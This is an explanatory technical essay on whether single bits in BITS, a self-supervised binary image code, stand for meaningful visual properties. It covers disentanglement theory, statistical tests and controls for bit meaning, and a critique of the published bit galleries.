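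When properties occur together, the loss favours bits for classes over bits for single attributes. Suppose fins, scales and water always appear together, and the network misreads each of them in 5% of views, independently. A bit that follows only the fins is wrong in 5% of views, while a bit that follows the majority of the three cues is wrong in only 0.7%, because at least two cues must be misread. The majority bit represents "fish" and has a lower loss than a bit for any one of the attributes.

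A bit that divides the classes arbitrarily is also stable across views. If the network misidentifies the class in 5% of views, and the wrong class falls on the same side of the division half the time, the bit is wrong in only 2.5% of views. This meaningless bit would have a lower loss than a bit that indicates whether a person is present but changes in 5% of views.

The code may also have more bits than there are independent properties that survive cropping and recolouring. If there were only 50 such properties, 50 bits could represent one each, but the coding rate would still reward spread in the other 206 directions, and those bits would have to be mixtures. The number of such properties in ImageNet pictures is unknown, so even a successful search for meaningful bits should not be expected to account for all 256.

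The same considerations affect whether a bit would keep its meaning if the projection head were restarted. It should if a few properties are clearly more stable than all their mixtures, but if thousands of codes have nearly the same loss, which one the head learns depends on its random starting weights. The entropy figures probably come from the model with restarts, since Zaher and colleagues compare retrieval with these codes to that model's score of 50.64. If so, the last head produced balanced, nearly independent bits within its ten epochs, so such statistics are poor evidence that a later head would learn the same bits.

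### Rare and correlated properties

Many nameable properties split images very unevenly. A property present in 5% of images has an entropy of 0.29 bits. Since the mean entropy over all bits in the code is 0.9, at most about one bit in seven can have an entropy that low, and only if all the others split images evenly. The coding rate also discourages rare properties, because a logit that has the same magnitude for every image and differs only in sign has 19% as much variance with a 5:95 split as with an even one.

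An evenly split bit can record a rare property by combining it with another property. For example, a bit could be 1 for outdoor pictures and 0 for indoor ones, with the values swapped whenever a bicycle is present. If half of the pictures with bicycles and half of those without are outdoors, this bit has an entropy of exactly 1. Cross-entropy discourages such a bit because combining the properties makes it change more often between views. Training is more likely to produce bits for broader divisions that are closer to an even split, such as indoors and outdoors, and none for bicycles.

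Real properties are also correlated. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples that bananas tend to be yellow, cows tend to stand on grass, and camels tend to stand on sand. Suppose half the pictures in a set show cows and half show camels, and 80% of each kind show the animal on its usual ground. The natural description would use one bit for the animal and one for the ground, but these bits share 0.28 bits of information. A bit for the animal and a bit for "unusual ground" share none. If independence were the only criterion, we would choose the second pair, even though its second bit means sand for a cow and grass for a camel.

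In this case the BITS objective would probably favor the natural pair of bits, animal and ground. With logits of equal size and B/ε² = 4, the determinant in the coding rate is 7.56 for that pair and 6.84 for animal and unusual ground, because the uneven split of the "unusual" bit lowers the determinant more than the correlation between animal and ground does. The "unusual" bit would also change more often between views. If the correlation is stronger, at 95% instead of 80%, the natural pair still has the larger determinant, 5.76 compared with 4.14.

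### When can a method find the true factors without labels?

Research on disentanglement addresses the same problem for real numbers. A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers changes with only one of the factors that generated the data. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can guarantee disentanglement for arbitrary unlabelled data. If z consists of two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which every component of f(z) depends on every component of z, while f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.

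In the simplest case, two independent, normally distributed numbers have the same variance. Their joint distribution looks the same after any rotation, although each rotated number mixes both originals. For other distributions, one can stretch each factor until it is normal, rotate, and undo the stretching. The same pictures could then have come from the original factors, z, or the mixed ones, f(z), and a method that learns from the pictures alone has no basis for choosing between them.

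Zaher and colleagues cite this work as showing that classical self-supervised methods do not encourage the decomposition of semantic factors, but its experiments did not test methods such as DINO. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six variants of the variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without labels. If BITS behaves similarly, readable bits in one training run are weak evidence that another run will produce them.

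The theorem does not rule out methods that make further assumptions about the model and the data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that structure in real data may lead some models to the true factors in practice. BITS assumes that cropping, recolouring and blurring should leave the code unchanged. This assumption helps to choose between codes, but it selects only for stability under those changes.

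XOR is the counterpart of rotation for bits. Yeredor (2010), in *Independent Component Analysis Over Galois Fields*, proved that independent bits can be recovered from their XOR mixtures if and only if none of the original bits is evenly split. The XOR of two uneven bits is closer to even than either of them, so the original bits are the combination with the lowest total marginal entropy. For example, two independent bits with 32:68 splits have a total entropy of 1.8, and replacing one with their XOR raises it to 1.89. BITS pushes its bits towards even splits, where this entropy difference disappears, so it has to rely on differences in stability instead.

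Barin-Pacela and colleagues showed that a method can recover which range a continuous factor falls into, even if it cannot recover the exact value. The factors may be correlated, but the boundaries between ranges must be sudden jumps in how common the values are, and each jump must occur at the same value whatever the other factors are. For example, people are usually upright or lying down and seldom at 45 degrees, whatever the background. A smooth, invertible map can bend these boundaries but cannot create or remove them, so a learned map that straightens them into a grid recovers the ranges, up to the order of the factors and the direction of each.

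BITS does not meet these conditions. Photographs hide some factors, such as a person behind a car, so the map from scene to image is not invertible. The theorem also covers only continuous factors, not properties that are either present or absent. Few of BITS's logits fall near the threshold between 0 and 1, but a steep enough network can create such a gap in any continuous quantity, so the gap is not evidence of a natural boundary.

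A practical version of the idea works on simple images. Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025, *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*) added a training term that rewards sharp, aligned changes in density. On Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes with six known factors, their method scored 80 out of 100 for disentanglement, compared with 71 and 70 for two earlier methods. They chose the settings using this same score, which can't be computed without knowing the true factors.

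*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the design of BITS. Its autoencoder rounds each number in its representation to one of ten learned values and reconstructs the image from the result. A strong penalty on large weights favours simple solutions, and the simplest way to reconstruct many images from few values is to use each value consistently. The researchers scored how far each number carried information about only one factor, with 1 as the maximum. The average over four image sets was 0.76, compared with 0.40 for a plain autoencoder, and it fell to 0.63 without the weight penalty. They write, "we do not understand why our method performs as well as it does."

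BITS uses the same rounding but has no decoder that must reconstruct an image from the bits, so this argument for consistent use does not apply to it. The data also differ. Hsu and colleagues used scenes with a handful of known, discrete factors and gave the model twice as many numbers as factors. They worry that their method may suit these benchmarks too well.

A discrete code can also help a network without being readable. Xu, Niethammer and Raffel compared disentangling autoencoders with models that describe an image in a short sequence of discrete symbols in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*. They trained simple classifiers on a few labelled images and tested them on new combinations of familiar factors, such as shape and position. Stronger pressure to disentangle made the results worse, and the models with discrete symbols did better.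 But linear classifiers worked poorly on the symbols themselves and well on the real-valued features in neighbouring layers. BITS could likewise improve its backbone features without producing readable bits.

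## How can one test whether a bit has a meaning?

A test of meaning compares the bits with labels from outside the model. Anyone with a trained model and its projection head could do this in five steps:

1. Run a set of images through the model and record each image's code.
2. Label the same images for many attributes, such as "person", "indoors" or "striped".
3. Within each object class, measure how well every bit matches every attribute.
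4. Keep the pairs of bit and attribute that match well and in the same direction in most classes, and test them on classes that played no part in the search.
5. Repeat the search with control bits that nobody expects to have a meaning, and compare the results.

### Codes and labels

ImageNet's validation set suits the first step because it contains 50,000 pictures, 50 from each class, that the model has not trained on. Each picture goes through the backbone and the projection head without recolouring or blurring, and every output above 0.5 becomes a 1. The logits are worth saving too, since some of the controls need them. A second pass with altered views shows how stable each bit is. A bit that changes in 30% of the second views is too noisy to match any property that survives the alterations.

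The labels can come from people or from existing classifiers. Yang and colleagues have already annotated the faces in ImageNet. For a wider range of attributes, *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (Laina, Asano and Vedaldi, 2022) applies a set of existing classifiers to ImageNet. Together, these classifiers can assign about 1,300 labels for objects, scenes, materials, textures, colours and photographic style.

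Both kinds of labels contain errors. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured an error rate of about 13% among paid online raters, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". If 13% of the labels for an evenly split attribute are wrong at random, a perfect bit will match only 87% of them, and the information it shares with the labels will fall from 1 bit to 0.44. The same error rate distorts the labels of rare attributes more. If 100 of 10,000 pictures show a bicycle, raters with this error rate would mark 87 of them correctly and 1,287 others by mistake.

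Systematic errors are harder to notice. If a person detector often reports people in empty boats, a bit that tracks boats will match its labels too well and appear to encode people. Someone should therefore check a sample of the automatic labels by eye.

### Three bits and one attribute

Suppose we have 100 tench pictures and 100 French horn pictures, and half the pictures in each class show a person. Bit A is 0 for every tench and 1 for every horn. In each class, bit B is 1 for 45 of the 50 pictures with a person and 5 of the 50 without. Bit C has the same counts as bit B for the tench, but for the horns it is 1 for 5 of the 50 pictures with a person and 45 of the 50 without.

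Within either class, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a picture shows a person. Bit B reduces this to the entropy of a 90:10 split, which is 0.47 bits, so it provides 0.53 bits of information. Bit C provides the same amount, because mutual information does not depend on the direction of the match.

| Score | Bit A | Bit B | Bit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the class | 1 | 0 | 0 |
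| Information about "person", within each class | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Information about "person", both classes pooled | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Correlation with "person" among tench | none | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correlation with "person" among horns | none | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Accuracy on horns of a rule learned from tench | 50% | 90% | 10% |

The information within classes rules out bit A but does not distinguish bit B, the reusable one, from bit C. The pooled information identifies bit B here, but only because people are equally common in both classes. If 90% of the horn pictures and 10% of the tench pictures showed a person, bit A would have 0.53 bits of pooled information about people, even though it has the same value for every picture in a class.

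The signed correlation within each class is enough to tell all three types apart. With many classes, we can report its average and the share of classes in which it has the same sign. Real bits will probably fall between these types. For example, a bit might be 1 for most horns and also be 1 somewhat more often when a person is present.

### Choosing a score

In small samples, chance matches always push mutual information up. With 50 pictures per class, even a bit set by coin flips will appear to carry about 0.014 bits of information about an attribute, and averaging over 1,000 classes does not remove this excess. To correct for it, we can shuffle the attribute's labels among the pictures of each class many times, recalculate the score after each shuffle, and subtract the average of these scores from the original.

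Other scores have worse problems. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 ways of scoring how well a concept describes a unit (any single number that a network computes from its input). They took units for which they had a suitable concept and damaged the labels, either by deleting half of the positive labels at random or by adding an equal number of false ones. A useful score should fall in both cases. The table gives the share of units for which each score fell, averaged over several vision and language models.

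| Score | Half of the labels deleted | Number of labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of activating inputs that show the concept | 99% | 0% |
| Precision: share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |

Their example is a unit that responds to dogs and cats. The correct description, "pet", has perfect recall and precision. But "animal", which is too broad, also has perfect recall, and "dog", which is too narrow, also has perfect precision. The usual gallery of pictures that activate a unit has the same weakness as recall. Even if every picture for which a bit is 1 contains a person, a viewer doesn't know how many pictures with people have a 0.

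Accuracy fails as a test of whether a bit matches a concept, mainly because many concepts are rare. If 5% of pictures show a bicycle, a bit that is always 0 agrees with the label "bicycle" on 95% of the pictures. Correlation avoids this problem, and it also did best when Oikarinen and colleagues checked which scores rank the correct concept above wrong ones.

However, correlations with the bits of BITS need careful interpretation, because most of these bits split the images fairly evenly. Visible faces, for example, are present in 17% of pictures, so their correlation with an evenly split bit cannot exceed 0.45, even if the bit is 1 for every picture with a face. It therefore helps to report the measured correlation alongside the highest one that the two frequencies allow. Within classes where about half the pictures show a person, the limit is close to 1.

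### Searching without fooling oneself

Testing each of 256 bits against each of 300 attributes takes 76,800 comparisons. Even if no bit were related to any attribute, about 3,840 of these would pass the usual 5% significance test. If each attribute were present in half of the example's 200 pictures, the best-matching bit and attribute would agree on about 65% of them by chance.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, 76,800, which gives a threshold of 0.00000065. A bit would then have to match, or contradict, the attribute on at least 136 of the 200 pictures. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/76,800, the next with 0.05/76,799, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

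Shuffling the labels corrects for the search while accounting for how bits and attributes overlap. We move each picture's whole list of attribute labels to another picture of the same class, repeat the search, and record the best score. After 1,000 shuffles, we keep only matches from the original labels that score higher than 95% of these best scores. Galleries of selected bits, such as those in *Self-Supervised Learning as Discrete Communication*, call for the same caution, because a person who looks through many bits for a pattern can find one by chance.

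With enough pictures, even trivial matches become statistically significant. In a set of 50,000 pictures, a bit that agrees with an evenly split attribute on 51.2% of them would pass even the strict threshold. It makes sense to decide before the search how strong a match has to be, for example a correlation of at least 0.5 within the typical class.

The next step is to test whether the match generalises to new classes. Faces appear in a quarter to half of the pictures in each of 110 classes. We could search for matching bits in 55 of these classes and test the selected bits in the other 55. A bit that matches by chance would keep its direction in about 27 or 28 of the new classes, and would do so in 40 or more with a probability below one in a thousand. Closely related classes, such as violins and cellos, should go into the same half. Otherwise, a bit that responds to something specific to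 string players would seem to generalise to new classes.

### What control bits should look like

A bit may match "person" well simply because the backbone's features are good, regardless of how they are turned into bits. A fair control is a random-hyperplane bit. To make one, we choose a random direction in the backbone's 768-dimensional feature space, make a cut perpendicular to it, and assign a 1 to every image on one side. We can place the cut so that the control bit splits the images as evenly as the bit we are testing.

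Each set of 256 such bits should go through the same search as the real code, and repeating the search on many sets would show how much the result varies. Random cuts through the features of BITS test whether its projection head adds anything, while random cuts through the features of a continuous model such as SimDINO test whether training with binary codes adds anything.

Rotated logits are a more specific control. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) used rotation to test whether individual units in image networks match concepts better than other directions in feature space do. They took the strongest 0.5% of each unit's responses and compared the image regions where these occurred with labels for 1,197 concepts. Randomly rotating the feature space could destroy the matches without making the features any worse at distinguishing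 images. If most directions had a meaning, the rotated units would have matched concepts about as well as the original ones.

To test this in BITS, we would randomly rotate the 256 logits before cutting them at zero. Suppose the logits are independent and equally strong, and one perfectly tracks whether a picture contains a person while the others are unrelated to it. After the rotation, the original person logit has a typical weight of only 1/16 in each new logit. If half the pictures contain a person, even the best new bit matches the presence of a person in only about 57% of them all. If information about people were spread over many logits, the rotated bits would match the presence of a person about as well as the original bits.

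Running a test for meaning on an untrained network shows how much meaning the test finds where training has put none. Results from language models suggest that this can be a lot. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a representation as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, to trained language models and to copies with random weights. Automatic scores of how well descriptions fit the features were often similar for both, especially in the larger models. However, features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular words or word fragments, while later layers of the trained networks had less word-specific features.

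In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. Autoencoders with parts fixed at random values, or kept close to them, scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Without this comparison, a score of 0.87 would have looked like strong evidence of learned meaning.

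For image codes, we should therefore expect bits from an untrained network to match some labels, most likely colours and textures. A trained backbone with an untrained head is also a useful control for BITS, because training continues from that state after each restart.

To test whether a meaning recurs, we can train the model again with a different random seed. A bit's position is arbitrary, and so is which of its two values is called 1, so we first have to pair the bits of the two codes. A standard assignment algorithm can find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total absolute correlation. It is better to calculate these correlations within classes, because two codes can both distinguish fish from other pictures and still have nothing else in common.

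### A person or a wide shot?

Photographers often step back to include a person, so a bit that seems to follow people may really follow how much of the scene is visible. Suppose 100 tench pictures divide like this:

| | Person | No person |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shot | 40 | 10 |
| Close-up | 10 | 40 |

A bit that is 1 for every wide shot matches "person" on 80 of the pictures and has 0.28 bits of information about it. But the bit never changes within the wide shots or within the close-ups, so it has no information about people in either group. A bit that was 1 exactly when a person was present would have 0.72 bits in each group. Only the 20 pictures that are wide shots without a person or close-ups with one can distinguish the two bits, so it is useful to collect more of these.

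This comparison depends on accurate labels for the competing attribute. If 10% of the shot labels were wrong at random, the wide-shot bit would be 1 for 97% of the shots labeled wide that contain a person but only 69% of those that don't, so it would again look like a person bit.

Comparing groups becomes impractical when there are dozens of competing attributes, because most combinations are too rare. We can instead train two simple classifiers to predict the bit, one from the class and all the attributes, and the other from the same inputs without "person". The difference between their losses on new pictures estimates how much "person" improves the prediction beyond the other inputs. If two attributes always occur together, no analysis of these photographs can separate them, so the test needs edited or specially taken pictures.

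### Quantized reverse probing

Researchers usually test what a representation contains with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a label from frozen features. Laina and colleagues instead predicted the representation from the labels. They first grouped the feature vectors of all images into K clusters of nearby vectors, with K usually set to 1,000. They then trained a linear classifier to predict an image's cluster from its list of concept labels, such as "person, brass, indoors". They used 80% of the images for training and validation, and measured the classifier's loss on the rest.

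If C is the cluster and Y the list of labels, then

I(C; Y) = H(C) − H(C | Y) ≥ H(C) − average loss on new images

The inequality holds for the same reason as the bound in the derivation of BITS. With 1,000 clusters of equal size, H(C) is about 10 bits. If the average loss is 3 bits, the labels account for at least 7 of those 10 bits. The information normally grows with K, so comparisons between models must use the same K, and Laina and colleagues report a normalised score with a maximum of 100.

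Reverse probing can find combinations of concepts that linear probes miss. For example, features might place red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles in four separate clusters at the corners of a square, with the two red clusters diagonally opposite each other. A linear probe for "red" fails because no straight line separates red from blue. Reverse probing succeeds because it predicts the cluster from the labels. The labels "red" and "square" each add to the score of the red-square cluster, which is the only one to receive both, so the method detects that the representation has grouped red squares.

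This strength limits the score's use as evidence of reusable factors. A representation with separate clusters for "tench with a person" and "horn with a person" can get a high score whether or not the two clusters have anything in common. The score shows that people could describe the groups, but testing for reuse across classes requires the signed comparison from the worked example.

Laina and colleagues ranked many self-supervised models this way. Among those built on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, MoCo-v3 and OBoW scored highest, at about 71.5. DINO scored 68.7, although its linear-probe accuracy was higher, at 75.3% compared with 74.6% for MoCo-v3 and 73.8% for OBoW. A network trained with ImageNet's class labels scored 83.2. Among vision transformers, the kind of backbone that BITS uses, DINO scored 81.5 and MoCo-v3 79.1, but the two had trained for different numbers of epochs.

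Models that use clustering in training tended to score higher than others with similar accuracy. The test is also based on clusters, which could favour these models, although MoCo-v3 does not train with clusters and the ranking stayed mostly the same for K from 1,000 to 3,000.

Much of this score comes from the object-class labels. For MoCo-v2, the ImageNet classes alone gave a score of 57.4, and adding labels for other objects, including people, raised it by 2.4 points. For MoCo-v3, adding those labels raised the score by 1.5 points. Adding labels can't reduce the true information, but some of the less relevant groups of labels lowered the score by up to 0.45 points, so gains of that size may be estimation error.

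Individual clusters can have a clear meaning even when the average gain is small. With ImageNet labels alone, two MoCo-v2 clusters could be described only as "French horn". When the classifier also received object labels, it confused the two much less often. Judging by its weights, "person" and related labels such as "human hand" distinguished them. Laina and colleagues found similar pairs for other objects that often appear with people, and report that all the methods they studied seemed to make this separation.

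Continuous models separated horn pictures with and without players years before BITS, so finding a similar division in a binary code is not evidence that binary training created it. The horn clusters also don't show whether the difference between them has the same direction in feature space as the difference between pictures of tench with and without anglers.

The learned relation between labels and clusters also depends on the kind of image. When Laina and colleagues applied it to ObjectNet, a dataset of objects in unusual settings and positions, the accuracy for MoCo-v2 fell from 40% to 13%. New classes from the same dataset are therefore an easier test than images from a different dataset.

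### From clusters to bit patterns

The same method can test bit patterns if the 256 possible patterns of a group of eight bits replace the clusters. The classifier then predicts the pattern from the labels. The entropy of the patterns minus the classifier's loss on new images gives a lower bound on how much information the patterns contain about the labels. The difference between the bound when the classifier receives only the ImageNet class and the bound when it also receives the other attributes estimates how much the patterns encode beyond the class.

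Testing patterns of several bits can reveal content that testing each bit separately misses. For example, a code might contain a class bit and, in place of a person bit, the XOR of class and person. A linear classifier that receives class and person as inputs cannot predict the XOR bit by itself. But the same kind of classifier can easily predict the two-bit pattern, because each of the four patterns corresponds to one combination of class and person.

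Full 256-bit patterns can't serve as clusters, because almost every picture would have its own. We would have to group codes by Hamming distance first or test smaller sets of bits. Sets chosen because they fit an attribute need to be confirmed on new classes. There are also far more sets to search than single bits, with over 32,000 pairs and about 2.8 million triples. Rotated logits are still a suitable control, using sets with the same number of bits.

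### Asking people

A bit might follow a property that nobody thought to label. People can find such properties, but different people should name the bit and check the name. One group looks at pictures with a 1 and pictures with a 0, drawn in equal numbers from several classes, and proposes a name. A second group sees only the name and predicts the bit for new pictures from other classes. If half of 40 new pictures have a 1, a person who guesses will get about 20 right and has less than a 1% chance of getting 28 or more. The test should also include random-hyperplane bits without the participants' knowledge, because people are good at finding a difference between any two groups of pictures.

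A third group could see the example pictures without a name and try to predict the bit. If this group does well and the group that received only the name does badly, people can learn the bit's rule but have trouble putting it into words. In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) showed people examples from groups that a model had formed without labels, then measured how well they understood those groups. Oikarinen and colleagues mention a related study of single units by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in which participants saw the inputs that activated a unit most and least and then judged new ones.

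The crowdsourcing study by Oikarinen and colleagues shows how far descriptions of units usually fall short. Earlier studies had mostly asked raters whether a description fits the inputs that activate a unit most. Here the raters marked which pictures show the described concept, and the researchers compared these marks with the unit's full range of activations. Labelling a full set of pictures for one description would have cost about $600, but the researchers tested 1,000 descriptions for $720 by choosing the most informative pictures and combining the raters' answers statistically.

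In a test on units from two image classifiers, descriptions from the best of five automatic methods had an average correlation of 0.19 with the activations, and the other methods reached between 0.12 and 0.16. Rating errors lower these figures, and each description had to name a single concept although many units respond to several. Even so, a bit with a correlation of 0.8, like bit B in the example, would be far easier to describe than a typical unit.

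### Automatic descriptions

Several methods generate such descriptions automatically. Some train or prompt a language model to describe the pictures that activate a unit most. CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained to relate images to text. MAIA uses a language model as an agent that examines pictures, generates or edits others, and checks how the unit's activation changes. For a binary code, these methods should be given pictures from the same classes for each value of the bit, or they will tend to describe the classes.

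A second model often does the checking as well, by predicting from the description when the unit is active. The resulting scores can be misleading, as Chen (2026) showed for language models in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. In a common test, a scoring model sees a description of a feature and some text with marked words, and decides whether the marked words fit the description. In the stored tests Chen analysed, examples that did not activate the feature had 3.6 marks on average, and those that did had 1.9. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number in the negative examples, reached an accuracy of 0.969 (averaged over positive and negative examples), compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

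This result makes a high score in such a test weak evidence for the description. Chen does not claim that the scoring models relied on this clue, or that published rankings of features are wrong. On text without such clues, one scoring model's predictions correlated with the activations at 0.33 on average when it used the real descriptions, and at 0.01 when it used descriptions of other features.

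In a test of image bits, the equivalent clue would be the class. If most pictures with a 1 are tench and most with a 0 are horns, the description "a person holding a fish" will predict the bit well even if the bit has nothing to do with people. Using equal numbers of 1s and 0s from each class removes this clue. Swapping descriptions between bits then shows how much of the score depends on having the right description. The test should also report the score of the best rule that ignores descriptions, for comparison.

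### Changing the picture or the bit

All these tests rely on correlations in existing pictures. One can also intervene, changing one thing and observing what else changes. *LINE* (2026) describes experiments in which an image-editing model removed an object from photographs and left the rest of the scene in place. When it removed volcanoes or steam trains, the activations of two units labelled with these concepts fell almost to zero. The editing sometimes failed or left visible artefacts, so an unexpected activation may be due to either a wrong label or a bad edit.

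To test a bit that seems to mean "person", we could remove people from pictures of many classes, add them to other pictures, and count how often the bit changes in the expected direction. Removing something else of similar size, such as a bush, would show how often the editing alone changes the bit.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) makes the more basic objection that interventions identify what a model relies on but do not check whether a description in words is correct. If a bit changes when a person disappears from a picture, the bit may depend on hands, skin or clothing. Further edits can narrow this down, such as leaving only the hand in the picture or replacing the person with a mannequin.

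Changing a bit is less informative in BITS than in the inner layers of a network, because the code is the final output and no later layer uses it. In a search by Hamming distance, flipping one bit of the query changes every distance by 1, which only reorders pictures that were already almost tied.

A better experiment would change the backbone's 768 numbers just enough to move one logit across zero while keeping the other bits the same. One could then run separately trained classifiers for "person" and for the object class on the altered numbers. If the bit stands for a person, the person classifier's output should change and the object classifier's should not, whatever the class. Small changes can also produce numbers that no real picture would produce and on which the classifiers are unreliable, so the experiment should include, as a control, changes of the same size that flip a random-hyperplane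 bit instead.

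## What has been found about single bits?

Zaher and colleagues published picture galleries for four of the 256 bits in a BITS code. Each gallery covers two or three ImageNet classes and separates the pictures within each class by whether the bit is 0 or 1. Together the galleries cover 11 of the 1,000 classes.

| Bit | Classes in the gallery | Property that Zaher and colleagues name |
|---|---|---|
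| 0 | Tench, French horn | People, or an object in a scene instead of on its own |
| 17 | Warplane, black stork, kite (the bird of prey) | None |
| 2 | Bassinet, bib, nipple (of a baby's bottle) | None |
| 121 | English springer, malinois (both dogs), church | None |

### Bit 0 and people

In the gallery for bit 0, the pictures with a 0 contain people and those with a 1 do not, for both the tench and French horn classes. Zaher and colleagues conclude that the bit encodes "a higher-level contextual attribute" rather than the class, and that single bits can represent cues shared across classes.

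There is a good case for this reading. Bit 0 separates tench pictures from one another, which a class bit could not do, and it divides pictures of an unrelated object, apparently by the same feature. Anglers and horn players are both associated with a 0, whereas the XOR of class and person would give them opposite values. The network also learned this without labels for people or classes. In the gallery, bit 0 behaves in these two classes as a reusable factor should.

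However, two classes are too few to show that a bit keeps the same direction across classes. If a bit tracked people in every class but its direction varied at random from class to class, it would still have the same direction in any two classes half the time. The gallery also doesn't show that binary training produced the split, since Laina and colleagues had already found the same split of French horn pictures in a continuous model.

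It is also unclear which property the bit tracks. According to the caption, it separates pictures with humans from pictures without, but according to the main text, it separates objects in isolation from objects in a scene with human presence or interaction. These are different factors, since a horn player in front of a white studio wall is a person without much of a scene, and a tench on a riverbank with nobody around is in a scene without a person. The bit's values for many pictures like these would show which description fits better.

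Classes in which people almost never appear, such as the rock beauty, a reef fish, would also help show whether bit 0 tracks people or scenes. If it tracks people, nearly all rock beauty pictures should have a 1. If it tracks scenes, pictures of the fish on a coral reef should have a 0 and pictures of it against a plain background should have a 1.

The entropy figures give some reason to describe bit 0 more broadly than "person". The average bit splits the images about 32 to 68, while only 17% of ImageNet pictures contain a face. If bit 0 is as balanced as the average bit, it is 0 for at least 32% of pictures, and almost half of those, or more, show no face. Some of these will show hands or people from behind, but the rest would have to share something else with the anglers and horn players, such as a busy background. However, Zaher and colleagues do not report the entropy of bit 0, so it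 may be less balanced than average.

### Three bits without names

Zaher and colleagues describe the shared properties for bits 17, 2 and 121 only in general terms, as "contextual, structural, or object-level cues" that stay the same across classes. Readers have to infer from the pictures what each bit stands for.

The classes suggest that one bit may track whether an object is in the air, since planes, storks and kites can be in the air or on the ground. Bit 2 may track babies, since a bassinet, a bib or a bottle may or may not appear with one. If it does, it should overlap with bit 0, because a baby is a person. This would be easy to check, because if bit 0 tracks people, it should be 0 for the pictures with a baby, whatever the value of bit 2. The published galleries don't include this comparison, since each shows only one bit on its own set of classes.

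The classes for bits 17 and 2 are also closely related. A bit that distinguishes flying from standing birds might work for planes because planes and flying birds have similar outlines against the sky, but it might fail to detect flying in pictures of balloons or frisbees. Dogs and churches have much less in common, so bit 121 is potentially the most interesting of the three, but what it encodes is also the hardest to guess.

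### Choosing the examples

Such galleries are weaker evidence the more bits and classes someone searched to find them. Suppose half the pictures in each of 100 classes show a person, and a gallery contains four pictures for each value of a bit in each of two classes, or 16 in all. For a bit unrelated to people, the probability that every picture for one value shows a person and no picture for the other does is 1 in 32,768. But 100 classes form 4,950 pairs, which makes about 1.27 million combinations with 256 bits, so we should expect about 39 of these perfect galleries by chance. With six pictures per value in each class instead of four, the expected number falls to 0.15.

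Zaher and colleagues do not explain how they chose the bits, the classes or the pictures, but two details suggest that they may not have searched for long. Bit 0 is the first bit of the code, so we would expect them to show it if they had not searched through the bits at all. Tench, French horn, English springer and church all belong to Imagenette, a subset of ten ImageNet classes that they also used for another figure. Ten classes form only 45 pairs, so with a single bit and four pictures per group, we would expect about 0.001 perfect galleries by chance. Chance would then poorly explain the gallery of bit 0, but a correlated property such as scenery could still explain it well.

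Knowing how Zaher and colleagues selected the examples would settle this, and so would numbers. They report no score for how well any bit matches any attribute label, and they do not report how many anglers have a 1. They also do not compare the bits with random-hyperplane bits or with bits from another model, and they did not test the chosen bits on held-out classes.

It is also not entirely clear which model the bits come from. Like the entropy figures, they probably come from the variant that restarts the projection head, since Zaher and colleagues compare searches that use the codes with that variant's score of 50.64. If so, the four bits acquired their meanings only in the last ten epochs, and bit 0 of the variant without restarts would have no particular connection with people. The restarted backbone also transfers less well to specialised collections, which is another reason to test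 the person split on photographs from outside ImageNet.

### How often people find a meaning in learned bits

Finding four readable bits shows only that at least 1.6% of the bits in the whole code are readable. Older research on attribute discovery gives a rough idea of what to expect, because it tried to learn bits that work like visual attributes without anyone labelling attributes first.

Rastegari, Farhadi and Forsyth (2012), in *Attribute discovery via predictable discriminative binary codes*, used class labels to learn a separate binary code for each image. Their method chooses bits that separate the classes unless there is strong visual evidence against it, so a dog that looks very different from other dogs can differ from them in some bits. They reported that the codes reveal a set of attributes that help to tell classes apart.

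Liu and colleagues later asked people to judge bits from this method and four others. Each method produced 32 bits for a collection of object pictures and 32 for a collection of scenes. The participants, university staff and students from many fields, each looked at eight randomly selected bits and decided whether the pictures with a 1 and the pictures with a 0 represented a consistent visual concept.

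| How the method makes its bits | Judged meaningful, objects | Judged meaningful, scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Random hyperplanes | 0% | 0% |
| Iterative quantization: rotates the data so that rounding to bits loses little | 20% | 22% |
| Spectral hashing: gives neighbouring images similar codes | 34% | 25% |
| Discriminative binary codes (Rastegari and colleagues) | 32% | 30% |
| Bits trained jointly with classifiers for the labelled classes | 71% | 43% |

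The study collected a little over 100 responses, or about 80 judgements per table entry if they were spread evenly. Differences of less than about 14 points could therefore be due to chance. But the zeros for random hyperplanes show that the participants did not see a concept in just any division of the pictures.

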